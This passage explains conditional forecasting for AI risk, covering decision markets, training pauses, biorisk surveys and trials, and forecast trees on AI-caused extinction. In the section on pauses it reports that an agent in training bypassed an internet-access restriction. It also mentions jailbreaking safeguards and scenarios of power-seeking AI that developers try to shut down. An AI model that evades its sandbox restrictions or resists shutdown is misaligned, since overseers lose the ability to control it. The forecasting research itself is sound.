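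Bolton Bailey ran the coin example as a real experiment and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders priced B well above A, although they knew that A was more likely to land heads, but the prices were correct by the close. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the early prices were badly biased, but he attributes this to the order of events, in which traders set prices, new information arrived, and then the organiser decided. He recommends avoiding that order.

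It may be hard to avoid when nobody knows the date of the decision. In a variant that Dynomight suggests, each day has a 1 in 30 chance of ending the market and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first. If the revelation comes first, a trader who paid p for B gains 1 − p when the coin is heads and otherwise gets a refund. If the market ends first, the organiser flips B, which is worth 0.59 on average. She breaks even when

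$$0.5 \times 0.59(1 - p) + 0.5(0.59 - p) = 0, \qquad p \approx 0.74$$

If nothing is revealed, the price of B therefore stays around 74 cents until the last day, far above both coins' true odds. AI legislation is more like this variant than like Bailey's experiment, because Congress could vote at almost any time and new test results keep arriving.

Hanson's answer is to run a short market before each possible decision date, with "wait and decide later" as a third option. In the worked example, traders betting just before the vote would already know whether there had been a warning shot. If there had been one, they would price a crossing at 60 cents with limits and 80 cents without them. If not, the prices would be 30 and 40 cents. In each case, the difference would be the true effect of the limits. But this is of little use to a planner who has to choose years ahead.

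### Getting closer to a causal answer

The most reliable fix is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight proposes rolling a 20-sided die. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip settles the decision. On any other number, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely. The prices then estimate what the policy would cause, because warning shots can't affect a coin flip. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest reports. Formal decision markets therefore use a related method. They give every action some chance of being chosen, with high probabilities for the promising ones, and increase the payoffs for unlikely actions so that forecasters have the same incentive to be honest about every action.

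Adopting national AI regulation on a coin flip would be hard to defend. Hanson prefers to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise have accepted. In the worked example, that is 7 of the 140 sets of limits, 3 of them after warning shots. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. In this example they would, because the 7 random rejections are pooled with 860 ordinary ones and the risk given "no limits" stays at 47%. A bet that counts only after a random rejection would give a risk of 57%, which is the right figure to compare with the 43% risk with limits. However, a trader would have to lock up money for years on a bet that counts in fewer than 1 in 100 futures.

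A natural experiment can sometimes replace deliberate randomization. Hanson has suggested markets on elections that count only if the vote is nearly tied, because chance then largely decides the winner. An AI market could count only if a bill passes or fails the Senate by one or two votes. But a narrowly passed law might be weaker than one with broad support, so the estimate might not apply to other laws.

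Forecasters can also control for the suspected common cause by giving separate probabilities for futures with and without a warning shot. The legislator can then reweight these herself and get 36% and 48%. Dynomight is wary of this because the forecaster has to include everything that affects both the policy and the outcome, and exclude anything the policy affects. For example, forecasters shouldn't hold the size of the largest training run fixed when judging a compute limit, since the limit works by shrinking that run.

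Putting the condition before the outcome is easier, and at least prevents the outcome from causing the condition. The sample question about a federal statute doesn't do this, because it requires the statute to be in force on 30 June 2028 but counts any threshold crossing by the end of 2029. A crossing in 2027 would count even though it might be the reason Congress acted. The question should count only crossings after 30 June 2028 and go unscored if one has already happened by then. This still doesn't address warning shots, which can come before both the statute and the crossing.

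### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasts are conditional on the absence of a policy. The AI Futures Project's dates for an Automated Coder assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

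Read literally, the condition failed in August, but annulling the forecasts for that reason seems too strict. If horizons double every four months, a complete two-week halt sets progress back by about 0.12 of a doubling, which leaves the horizon 8% shorter than it would have been. A milestone expected in mid-2028 would arrive two weeks late. The real effect on the field was probably smaller, since the August pause covered only part of one company's training. The September pause was broader, but even a three-month halt across the whole industry would delay the milestone by about three months, a smaller shift than the one caused by Kokotajlo's choice of starting uplift.

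The motive for a pause matters as well as its length. OpenAI stopped in order to strengthen safeguards, and it is debatable whether a company that halts training to fix its security is "deliberately slowing development". Someone has to judge the company's motives if the condition depends on them, or estimate how fast the company would otherwise have moved if the condition depends on the size of the delay. An announced halt of a stated length is easier to check.

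A forecaster who decides after the event whether a pause voids her forecast has a reason to decide in her own favour. Suppose she makes 100 forecasts at 70% probability and only 50 come true. Some company pauses during 60% of the forecast periods, equally often for hits and misses. If she discards every miss that coincided with a pause but counts every hit, she drops 30 of the 50 misses. Her record is then 50 out of 70, or 71%, which makes her look almost perfectly calibrated.

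A neutral judge who annulled every forecast interrupted by a pause would bias the scores, because companies pause in response to danger. Suppose developers cross a threshold in 50 of 100 possible futures. Companies pause in 30 of those 50, having seen what their models can do, and in 10 of the others. If the pauses come too late to prevent any crossing, the true probability without them is still 50%. But the judge would count only the 60 futures without a pause, and a crossing happens in 20 of those, or 33%. A forecaster who correctly gave 50% would look too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project's dates come from a model that leaves out deliberate slowdowns, so they are closer to P(T | do(no pause)), the probability of a crossing if pauses were ruled out, than to P(T | no pause), the probability in futures where no pause happens.

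One solution is to extend the deadline instead of annulling the question.

> What is the probability that a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind meets the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by 30 June 2028? Three reviewers, named in advance, will decide by majority vote from published evidence. They will extend the deadline by one day for each day, starting on 1 January 2027, that at least two of the three companies have suspended all training of their most capable models, for safety reasons or under a legal order. Partial suspensions and delayed releases do not count.

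This question always gets a score, and pauses like those of August 2026 would not have changed its deadline. The rule for extending the deadline adds too much time if research on algorithms continues during a suspension, because the companies would need less than the extra time to catch up. It also ignores pauses by a single leading company, which could matter a great deal if its rivals are far behind.

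### Forecasts that change the policy

The workshop's 7% probability for restrictions on self-calling programs came with advice that making the policy more likely could be worthwhile. Metaculus designed the project to support US policymakers. If it had persuaded them to pursue the restrictions, the 7% would have been too low because people read the forecast. Economists and computer scientists call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of voters who respond to predictions about an election.

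A forecast can help bring about what it predicts, and this can be useful. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise attract the investment that makes it come true. Compute growing as forecast would then be weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the economics.

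Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose a compute limit would cut the risk of a crossing from 48% to 36%, and that the chance of adoption equals whatever risk the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 48%, the government adopts the limit with probability 0.48, and the true risk falls to 0.48 − 0.12 × 0.48, or about 42%. To be accurate she has to publish a figure f that is still correct after people react to it:

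$$f = 0.48 - 0.12f, \qquad f \approx 0.43$$

Nobody knows how strongly a government will react to a warning, and if no one crosses the threshold, that alone doesn't show whether the warning worked or was never needed.

Separate forecasts for each policy avoid part of this difficulty, provided they are causal. The causal forecasts in the worked example, 36% and 48%, stay correct however many legislators act on them. Publishing the conditional forecasts, 43% and 47%, could make them inaccurate, because they depend on why governments adopt limits. If publication persuaded half of all governments to adopt limits regardless of warning shots, the conditional figures would become 36% and 48%. If publication only raised the chance of limits after a warning shot to 60%, they would become 48% and 44%.

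Even causal estimates can change if developers respond to the forecast. A company that expects a limit on large training runs has a reason to finish its largest run early, which could lead it to cross a capability threshold sooner, whether or not the limit passes.

Forecasters who want a particular policy also have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose one believes the probability is 48% without limits and 36% with them, but publishes 90% and 36%. If the 90% persuades the government to adopt limits, the forecast without limits is annulled, and only the 36%, which the forecaster believes, is scored. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a similar result by Othman and Sandholm for some decision markets, in which a fully informed trader with no prior stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win. Occasionally rejecting policies at random would allow the 90% to be scored, but only in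 the few cases where the government turned down limits that it had meant to adopt.

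## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

In a survey, a researcher asks people for their probabilities directly, without a market or payouts. She usually starts with a baseline, or unconditional forecast, because asking about alarming conditions first might push it up. She then asks for the forecast under one condition at a time, keeping the outcome and deadline the same, so that a change in the answer should reflect only the condition. Finally, she checks whether the answers are consistent with one another.

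The check requires one more answer, the probability of the condition. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic caused by people at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI models pass a certain biology test, and gives them a 10% chance of passing it. The law of total probability then fixes the risk if they don't pass:

$$P(T \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{0.3\% - 0.1 \times 1.5\%}{0.9} \approx 0.17\%$$

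If she keeps 0.3% as the risk without the condition, because that was her figure for an ordinary year, her overall risk becomes 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%, so she has to change at least one answer. Anyone who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds also can't consistently put the probability of the condition above 20%, because at 20% the futures in which the models pass already account for the entire 0.3%.

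The researcher has to run this check on each person's answers, because group medians can break the rule even when each person's answers are consistent. In the invented example below, three forecasters all give the condition a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | Risk if the condition holds | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 2% |
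| Median | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Researchers who ask for whole trees of linked questions can run the same check at every branch.

### How people and language models handle conditions

A forecaster who says that the risk would be 1.5% under some condition is also predicting what she will believe if she learns that the condition holds. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people's beliefs work this way. Princeton students looked through decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square, and drew one card face down. Some students saw half of the card and estimated the probability of what was on the other half. Others made the same estimate while only supposing that the first half showed, say, a dog. Those who saw half of the card missed the true probability by 9 percentage points on average, and those who only supposed missed by 16. With different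 decks, the errors were 13 and 21 points.

A third experiment was closer to real forecasting. Students estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 election. Those who had just learned that he got the same result in another state gave an average of 64%, and those who only supposed it gave 53%. A control group with no information about another state gave 51%, so supposing the other result made almost no difference.

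Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to imagine what they would believe if a supposition were true. This could be especially difficult when the condition is unprecedented, such as an AI system that outperforms expert virologists. If experts behave like the undergraduates in the study, their conditional forecasts will be too close to their baselines. But the undergraduates were thinking about playing cards and an old election, so the size of the effect may be different for experts forecasting AI.

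Researchers can test language models on far more questions than any expert would answer. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had 15 models predict stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against their answers. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% for the two ranges combined, more than their sum of 78.33%. A gambler who bet on the separate ranges and against the combined one would profit whatever the stock did.

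The guaranteed profit was about 100 times larger for the least coherent model than for the most coherent one, while the models differed much less in accuracy. Incoherence increased when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks at once, and it could increase tenfold when they added irrelevant details to the prompt. They didn't ask conditional questions, but the two-stock result is relevant because a conditional probability depends on how likely two events are to happen together.

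Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models' conditional answers in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One check was whether a model's probability of A, multiplied by its probability of B given A, equals its probability of both. Models that did worse on checks of this kind were also less accurate forecasters, with a correlation above 0.9.

Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted a model's answers until they agreed with each other. The answers improved on the consistency checks the program targeted but not on others, and they became no more accurate.

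Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They trained a small model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions, along with its reasons, and reconcile them. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened, improved by 9.3%, and violations of the probability rules fell by 82% to 90%. Without the reasons, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. Using a formula to move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved accuracy by 2.8%.

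Yuan and colleagues studied language models rather than people, and simpler rules than those for conditional probabilities. Still, their result suggests that a researcher who finds an inconsistency should show the expert the answers that conflict and ask which of the reasons behind them the expert now doubts. Correcting the numbers by formula would be quicker, but the numbers alone don't show which answer is wrong.

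### The biological risk study

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios about what AI models could do by the first quarter of 2026, and under scenarios that added safeguards.

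| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. The experts' median forecast of the risk was five times higher if AI matched the best team on the test, rising from about one such epidemic every 330 years to one every 67. The generalists gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row were protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), a requirement to keep the most advanced models closed, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers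 and orders. In the median forecast, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. Because the experts compared futures with the same AI capability, this result is closer to a causal estimate than most policy forecasts are.

The 0.4% risk with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25%. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% after the 1.5%, which could make it seem that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

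Individual experts disagreed far more than these medians suggest. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters almost the same baseline question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. These figures differ 200-fold, so the choice of expert can change the forecast much more than the virology condition, which changed it fivefold.

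The experts also misjudged when AI would meet the condition. Most expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

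This input error affects the baseline, in which the experts had given little weight to futures with the capability. It does not affect the risk of about 1.5% that their own answers implied once they learned that AI had met the condition.

Experts in general may not have changed their estimates that much. The 77 forecasters answered after August 2025, when the o3 result had been public for months, and their median was still 0.3%. They were a different group, and the spread of answers was so wide that medians from two small samples could easily differ by chance. Some may not have known about the result, may have thought that AI companies had since improved their safeguards, or may have doubted that a high score on a virology test adds much risk.

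### The forecasts of a laboratory trial

The Institute surveyed the 77 because of an experiment that addressed this doubt directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran with 153 novices in summer 2025. For eight weeks the novices worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models without their safety filters. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

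Before anyone knew the results, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how often both groups would succeed, and the superforecasters came closest. The virologists were the furthest off, although they knew the laboratory work best. But their median forecasts for the two groups imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the other forecasters' medians imply about 2 times. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core tasks is also 1.3, with a wide range from 0.7 to 2.4. It pools data from the whole workflow to compensate for the small number of successes.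 So the virologists may have misjudged how hard the tasks were for novices more than the other forecasters did, but still predicted the effect of AI best.

The trial shows that the forecasts of success were too high, but the effect of AI is much less clear. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in that group would have completed the tasks. Only 4 did, which is far too few to explain by chance. But only 5 of the 76 people without AI succeeded, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The results are consistent with any effect from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI to raising it 2.6-fold. That range includes the median forecast that AI would roughly double the rate.

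Hong and colleagues found other signs that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The group forecast of the 15 people who had predicted the trial best also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

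The survey was partly meant to record how forecasters would revise their risk estimates after different trial results. Parry and colleagues report answers about an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The actual success rate was 5.2%, and the median risk forecast afterwards was 0.2%, close to the 0.3% estimated for a 5% success rate.

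The size of the revision matches these answers less well. They imply that a forecaster who expects a success rate of 25% and then learns that it is 5% should cut her risk estimate by more than half. The median forecaster had expected 27%, but the median risk estimate fell by only a third, and nearly half of the group didn't change their estimates at all. The students in Zhao's experiments, by contrast, changed their estimates more when they learned something than when they supposed it.

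This comparison is rough because the imagined trial was set a year later and used different models, and the published medians can hide how well each person's answers matched. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers before the second survey. The answers then became much less spread out, so some forecasters may have been moving towards the group instead of responding to the trial. The fall in the median is also fragile. Parry and colleagues note that one of their charts gives 0.2% where the text gives 0.3%, because the two figures cover different sets of forecasters. Dropping or including 12 people can therefore shift the median as much as the trial did. A better test would publish, for each person, the estimate they said they would give after a result like the real one and the estimate they actually gave.

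### When the condition is a proxy

The experts in the July 2025 study presumably cared about the virology test because they took a high score as a sign that AI could help people make dangerous viruses. The trial suggests that this connection is weak, at least for novices. Its organisers chose the AI models partly for their scores on the same test, including o3, which had matched the virologists. AI had therefore met the condition, but it gave the novices in the trial little or no help.

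A condition of this kind is a proxy, an event that is easy to check and stands in for one that is hard to check. Write B for passing the benchmark and H for AI giving real practical help. A forecast conditional on B is an average over futures with and without the help:

$$P(T \mid B) = P(T \mid H, B)\,P(H \mid B) + P(T \mid \text{not } H, B)\,P(\text{not } H \mid B)$$

Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1.8% if AI gives real help and 0.3% if it doesn't. She thinks a model that matches the virologists has an 80% chance of giving real help, so her conditional forecast is 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%. After reading the trial, she lowers the 80% to 20%, and the forecast falls to 0.2 × 1.8% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.6%. She has not changed the condition or her estimates of the risk with and without real help. Her first forecast was conditioned on the benchmark, so it included her error about what the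 benchmark result means in practice, and a planner who saw only the 1.5% could not have found that error.

Judging by the published medians, experts may have read too much into the test. Their median risk was 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. A good test score seems much less alarming than millions of people gaining the ability to make a virus. The gap is small enough to be noise, and AI that matches virologists could also help trained biologists. But the experts don't seem to have made much allowance for the possibility that a good test score would make no difference in a laboratory.

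Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why the models did better on tests than when novices used them. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although judging whether cells are healthy requires looking at them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

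Some of these problems may shrink as models improve and people get used to them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result, which applies only to the models of mid-2025, as a worst-case estimate. After learning the results, the forecasters still expected the success rate with AI to rise, though only to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

One remedy is to condition forecasts on how much AI helps people, rather than on its test scores. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI met two conditions. It would have to raise the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and produce significant results in a study of the operational side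 of an attack. The report describes all its forecasts as highly uncertain, but readers don't have to guess what a test score means for a novice in a laboratory.

Practical help, however, takes longer to measure. A benchmark may take days to run, while Active Site's trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and the paper appeared six months later. Even then, the trial couldn't settle whether AI meets a condition like the 10-point rise. The upper end of its range was a 2.6-fold increase, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points. A question writer who uses such a trial as a condition therefore has to specify the trial's size as well as its result.

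> Suppose that by 31 December 2028 researchers publish a randomized trial in which at least 300 novices attempt the three core tasks of Active Site's 2025 trial, half of them with AI models released in 2027 or later. Suppose also that the share who complete all three tasks is at least 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. What is the probability that between 1 January 2029 and 31 December 2031 people cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000? If nobody publishes such a trial, or the difference is smaller, the question is not scored.

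The minimum of 300 participants makes it less likely that the condition will be met by luck. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it, a true gain of 5 points. A trial with 150 people in each group would have about a one in 20 chance of showing a gain of 10 points or more. With 75 in each group, roughly the size of the 2025 trial, the chance would be about one in eight.

Even this condition is partly a proxy, because Active Site gave its novices a working laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. The forecasters treated the trial as only partial evidence about outbreaks. When they imagined AI making novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of outbreak risk only about doubled.

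## Conditional forecast trees

The biological risk survey used conditions chosen by its researchers, and one of them, a high score on a virology test, turned out to be a weak sign of the practical help that worried the experts. Another approach is to ask experts which events would change their forecasts, and then measure by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which produces a small network of questions in which each answer changes the probability of the next answer and of a final outcome.

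The final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. This is far more extreme and distant than a hazard threshold, so planners concerned with thresholds can learn more from the method than from the probabilities.

### From interviews to questions

The Institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability the most. After choosing the best of these events, they estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070, taking the earlier event as given. The Institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led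 to one of the most valuable questions.

The experts were not a representative group. The Institute found them through its funders and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The median expert in the Institute's 2022 tournament had said 3%.

A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions. One interviewee had imagined AI systems depriving many people of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The team wrote a question that would be answered yes if any one of five criteria were met. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. These criteria are much easier to check than the original idea, but they leave out the inadequate response, which may have been much of what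 worried the interviewee.

Rating all 75 questions carefully, at 20 minutes each, would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. The Institute therefore had eight superforecasters give quick answers, at about a minute per question. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for the experts. The Institute used these answers to choose 13 questions for a longer survey, including two popular ones from Metaculus and two drawn at random from the low-ranked questions as a check.

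All eight superforecasters answered the 13 questions in detail. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question had only four to six expert answers. Later, seven of the superforecasters rated two more of the Institute's own questions and eight popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

The random check showed that the stand-ins had ranked a question about AI systems buying goods autonomously in the bottom half, although the real experts rated it the second most informative of the questions resolving by 2030. The stand-ins had probably discarded other questions that the experts would have rated highly.

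### The value of information

The Institute scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast of the final outcome. Let U be the final outcome and c the condition. The score uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

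It is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

The most informative question possible would reveal whether U happens. Its value is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%:

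$$\text{VOI}_{\max} = -P(U)\ln P(U) - \big(1-P(U)\big)\ln\big(1-P(U)\big)$$

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the percentage of the maximum, which is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that she expects the answer to remove.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% overall and at 20% if the condition holds, and gives the condition a 30% chance. The risk without it must be

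$$P(U \mid \text{not } c) = \frac{0.10 - 0.3 \times 0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.057$$

The divergence is 0.0444 if the condition holds and 0.0119 if it doesn't, so

$$\text{VOI} = 0.3 \times 0.0444 + 0.7 \times 0.0119 \approx 0.0216$$

The maximum score for a 10% forecast is 0.325, so this question scores about 6.7% of that, even though a "yes" would double the risk.

Scores on this scale are low even for conditions that most people would call important. In the first example of a compute condition, a developer had a 50% chance of crossing the threshold with a very large training run and a 20% chance without one, yet that condition scores only about 7%. A score of 1% or 2% is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss a condition than it may seem.

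The percentage also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster was initially. The superforecasters in the study gave an average extinction risk of 0.25%, and the experts 16.8%. The maximum is about 26 times higher at the experts' average than at the superforecasters', so 1% of it represents much more information for the typical expert. The Institute used percentages so that it could compare questions across people who start from very different forecasts.

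### What the forecasters found informative

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of money, voting or travel | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
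| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, difficult alignment, little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| The United States restricts computing capacity | 2050 | 0.13% | Not asked |

The figures are average percentages of the maximum. Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers intend.

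Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters found the Institute's questions on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = .025). Among later questions, the Institute's were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is. The Institute chose the platform questions for their popularity, and platforms don't try to write questions that predict extinction. It chose some of its own questions because the same superforecasters had found them informative in the quick round. That selection may not have helped much, though, since the quick and careful scores for the 2030 questions had a correlation of only 0.03. Every superforecaster had scored the revenue question at zero in the quick round, but two months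 later it ranked second among the 2030 questions.

A correlation that low also casts doubt on the ranking. The forecasters spent more time on the second round, and the Institute had reworded some questions, so a large change isn't surprising. But it is hard to know which ranking a third round would resemble. The later questions were more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, although a few very high scores can produce a correlation that high.

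Single answers dominate several of the averages. One superforecaster gave the question about people locked out of money, voting or travel a 0.5% chance of resolving positively, but said that if it did, their estimate of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven answers average about 0.5%, compared with 3.55% for all eight. The same person had scored the question at 1.8% in the quick round, and had given the pathogens question 43%, which fell to 1.2% after the Institute reworded that question.

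McCaslin and colleagues kept these answers in the average, reasoning that one unusual person among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. This is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on which eight people took part. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two individual questions.

The two groups would also update in opposite directions on learning that no aligned AGI existed by 2070. The experts would raise their risk estimates by half on average, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The experts presumably pictured a world with dangerous AGI. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the superforecasters may have inferred that no AGI existed at all. Two careful readers can therefore interpret the same condition in opposite ways when it combines events they think are related differently.

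### What the low scores for compute and policy mean

The superforecasters gave the revenue question 1.68%, partly because they thought rapid growth had only a one in three chance. They gave the question on US computing restrictions 0.13%. Taken literally, this means that learning whether the United States had restricted computing would barely change their forecast of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

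They may still have thought restrictions would have an effect. In the earlier warning-shot example, limits on compute cut the risk of a crossing by 12 points, but the conditional forecasts with and without them were only 4 points apart. The question of whether the government adopts the limits would therefore score only 0.05% of the maximum. If the government adopted them at random, still in 14% of futures, the question would score only about 0.5%, because the answer would usually be "no" and would change the forecast little. An effective policy can therefore score low if governments rarely adopt it, or adopt it only in an emergency.

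The wording may have lowered the score further, because the question covered any legal limit on the computing capacity available to a company, project or person, anywhere in the United States, before 2050. A local government's limit would count, even if no leading AI developer had ever operated there.

The experts gave a high score, 10.19%, to the question that combined high spending on AI with difficult alignment and little political attention. This is little evidence of whether they thought spending itself would be informative, because spending mainly determines when to check the other two criteria. Those criteria apply within three years of the world's total spending on machine learning compute reaching $1 trillion.

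There is also reason to expect compute to matter much more for threshold dates than for extinction by 2100. In a related project that all eight superforecasters joined, participants gave the probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median was 90% among those who doubted that AI posed a large risk and 88% among those who feared it. If nearly everyone expects very capable AI by 2100, slower compute growth mostly changes when it arrives. That delay affects extinction by 2100 only if the extra time makes people safer or the delay is very long.

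How much the compute growth rate changes the forecast of a threshold crossing depends on the deadline. The invented forecast puts the crossing after 2 years with fast growth and 5 years with slow growth. If the dates follow normal distributions with the narrower standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 years, the chance of a crossing within three and a half years is 93% with fast growth and 16% with slow growth, so knowing the growth rate scores about 51% of the maximum. Within ten years, a crossing is almost certain either way, so knowing the growth rate would hardly change the forecast.

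These figures are invented and deliberately give compute a strong effect. They show that a condition can be very informative about one outcome and nearly irrelevant to another, so planners should not use scores on extinction to rank conditions for threshold forecasts. They would have to repeat the survey with the threshold as the final outcome.

### Combining conditions in a tree

Rating questions individually isn't enough to build a tree, because their answers may be related. For example, an AI is more likely to kill a million people in a world where developers have already had to shut down an AI that sought power. Once a forecaster knows that one of these events has happened, learning about the other may add little, so the two questions' scores can't simply be added.

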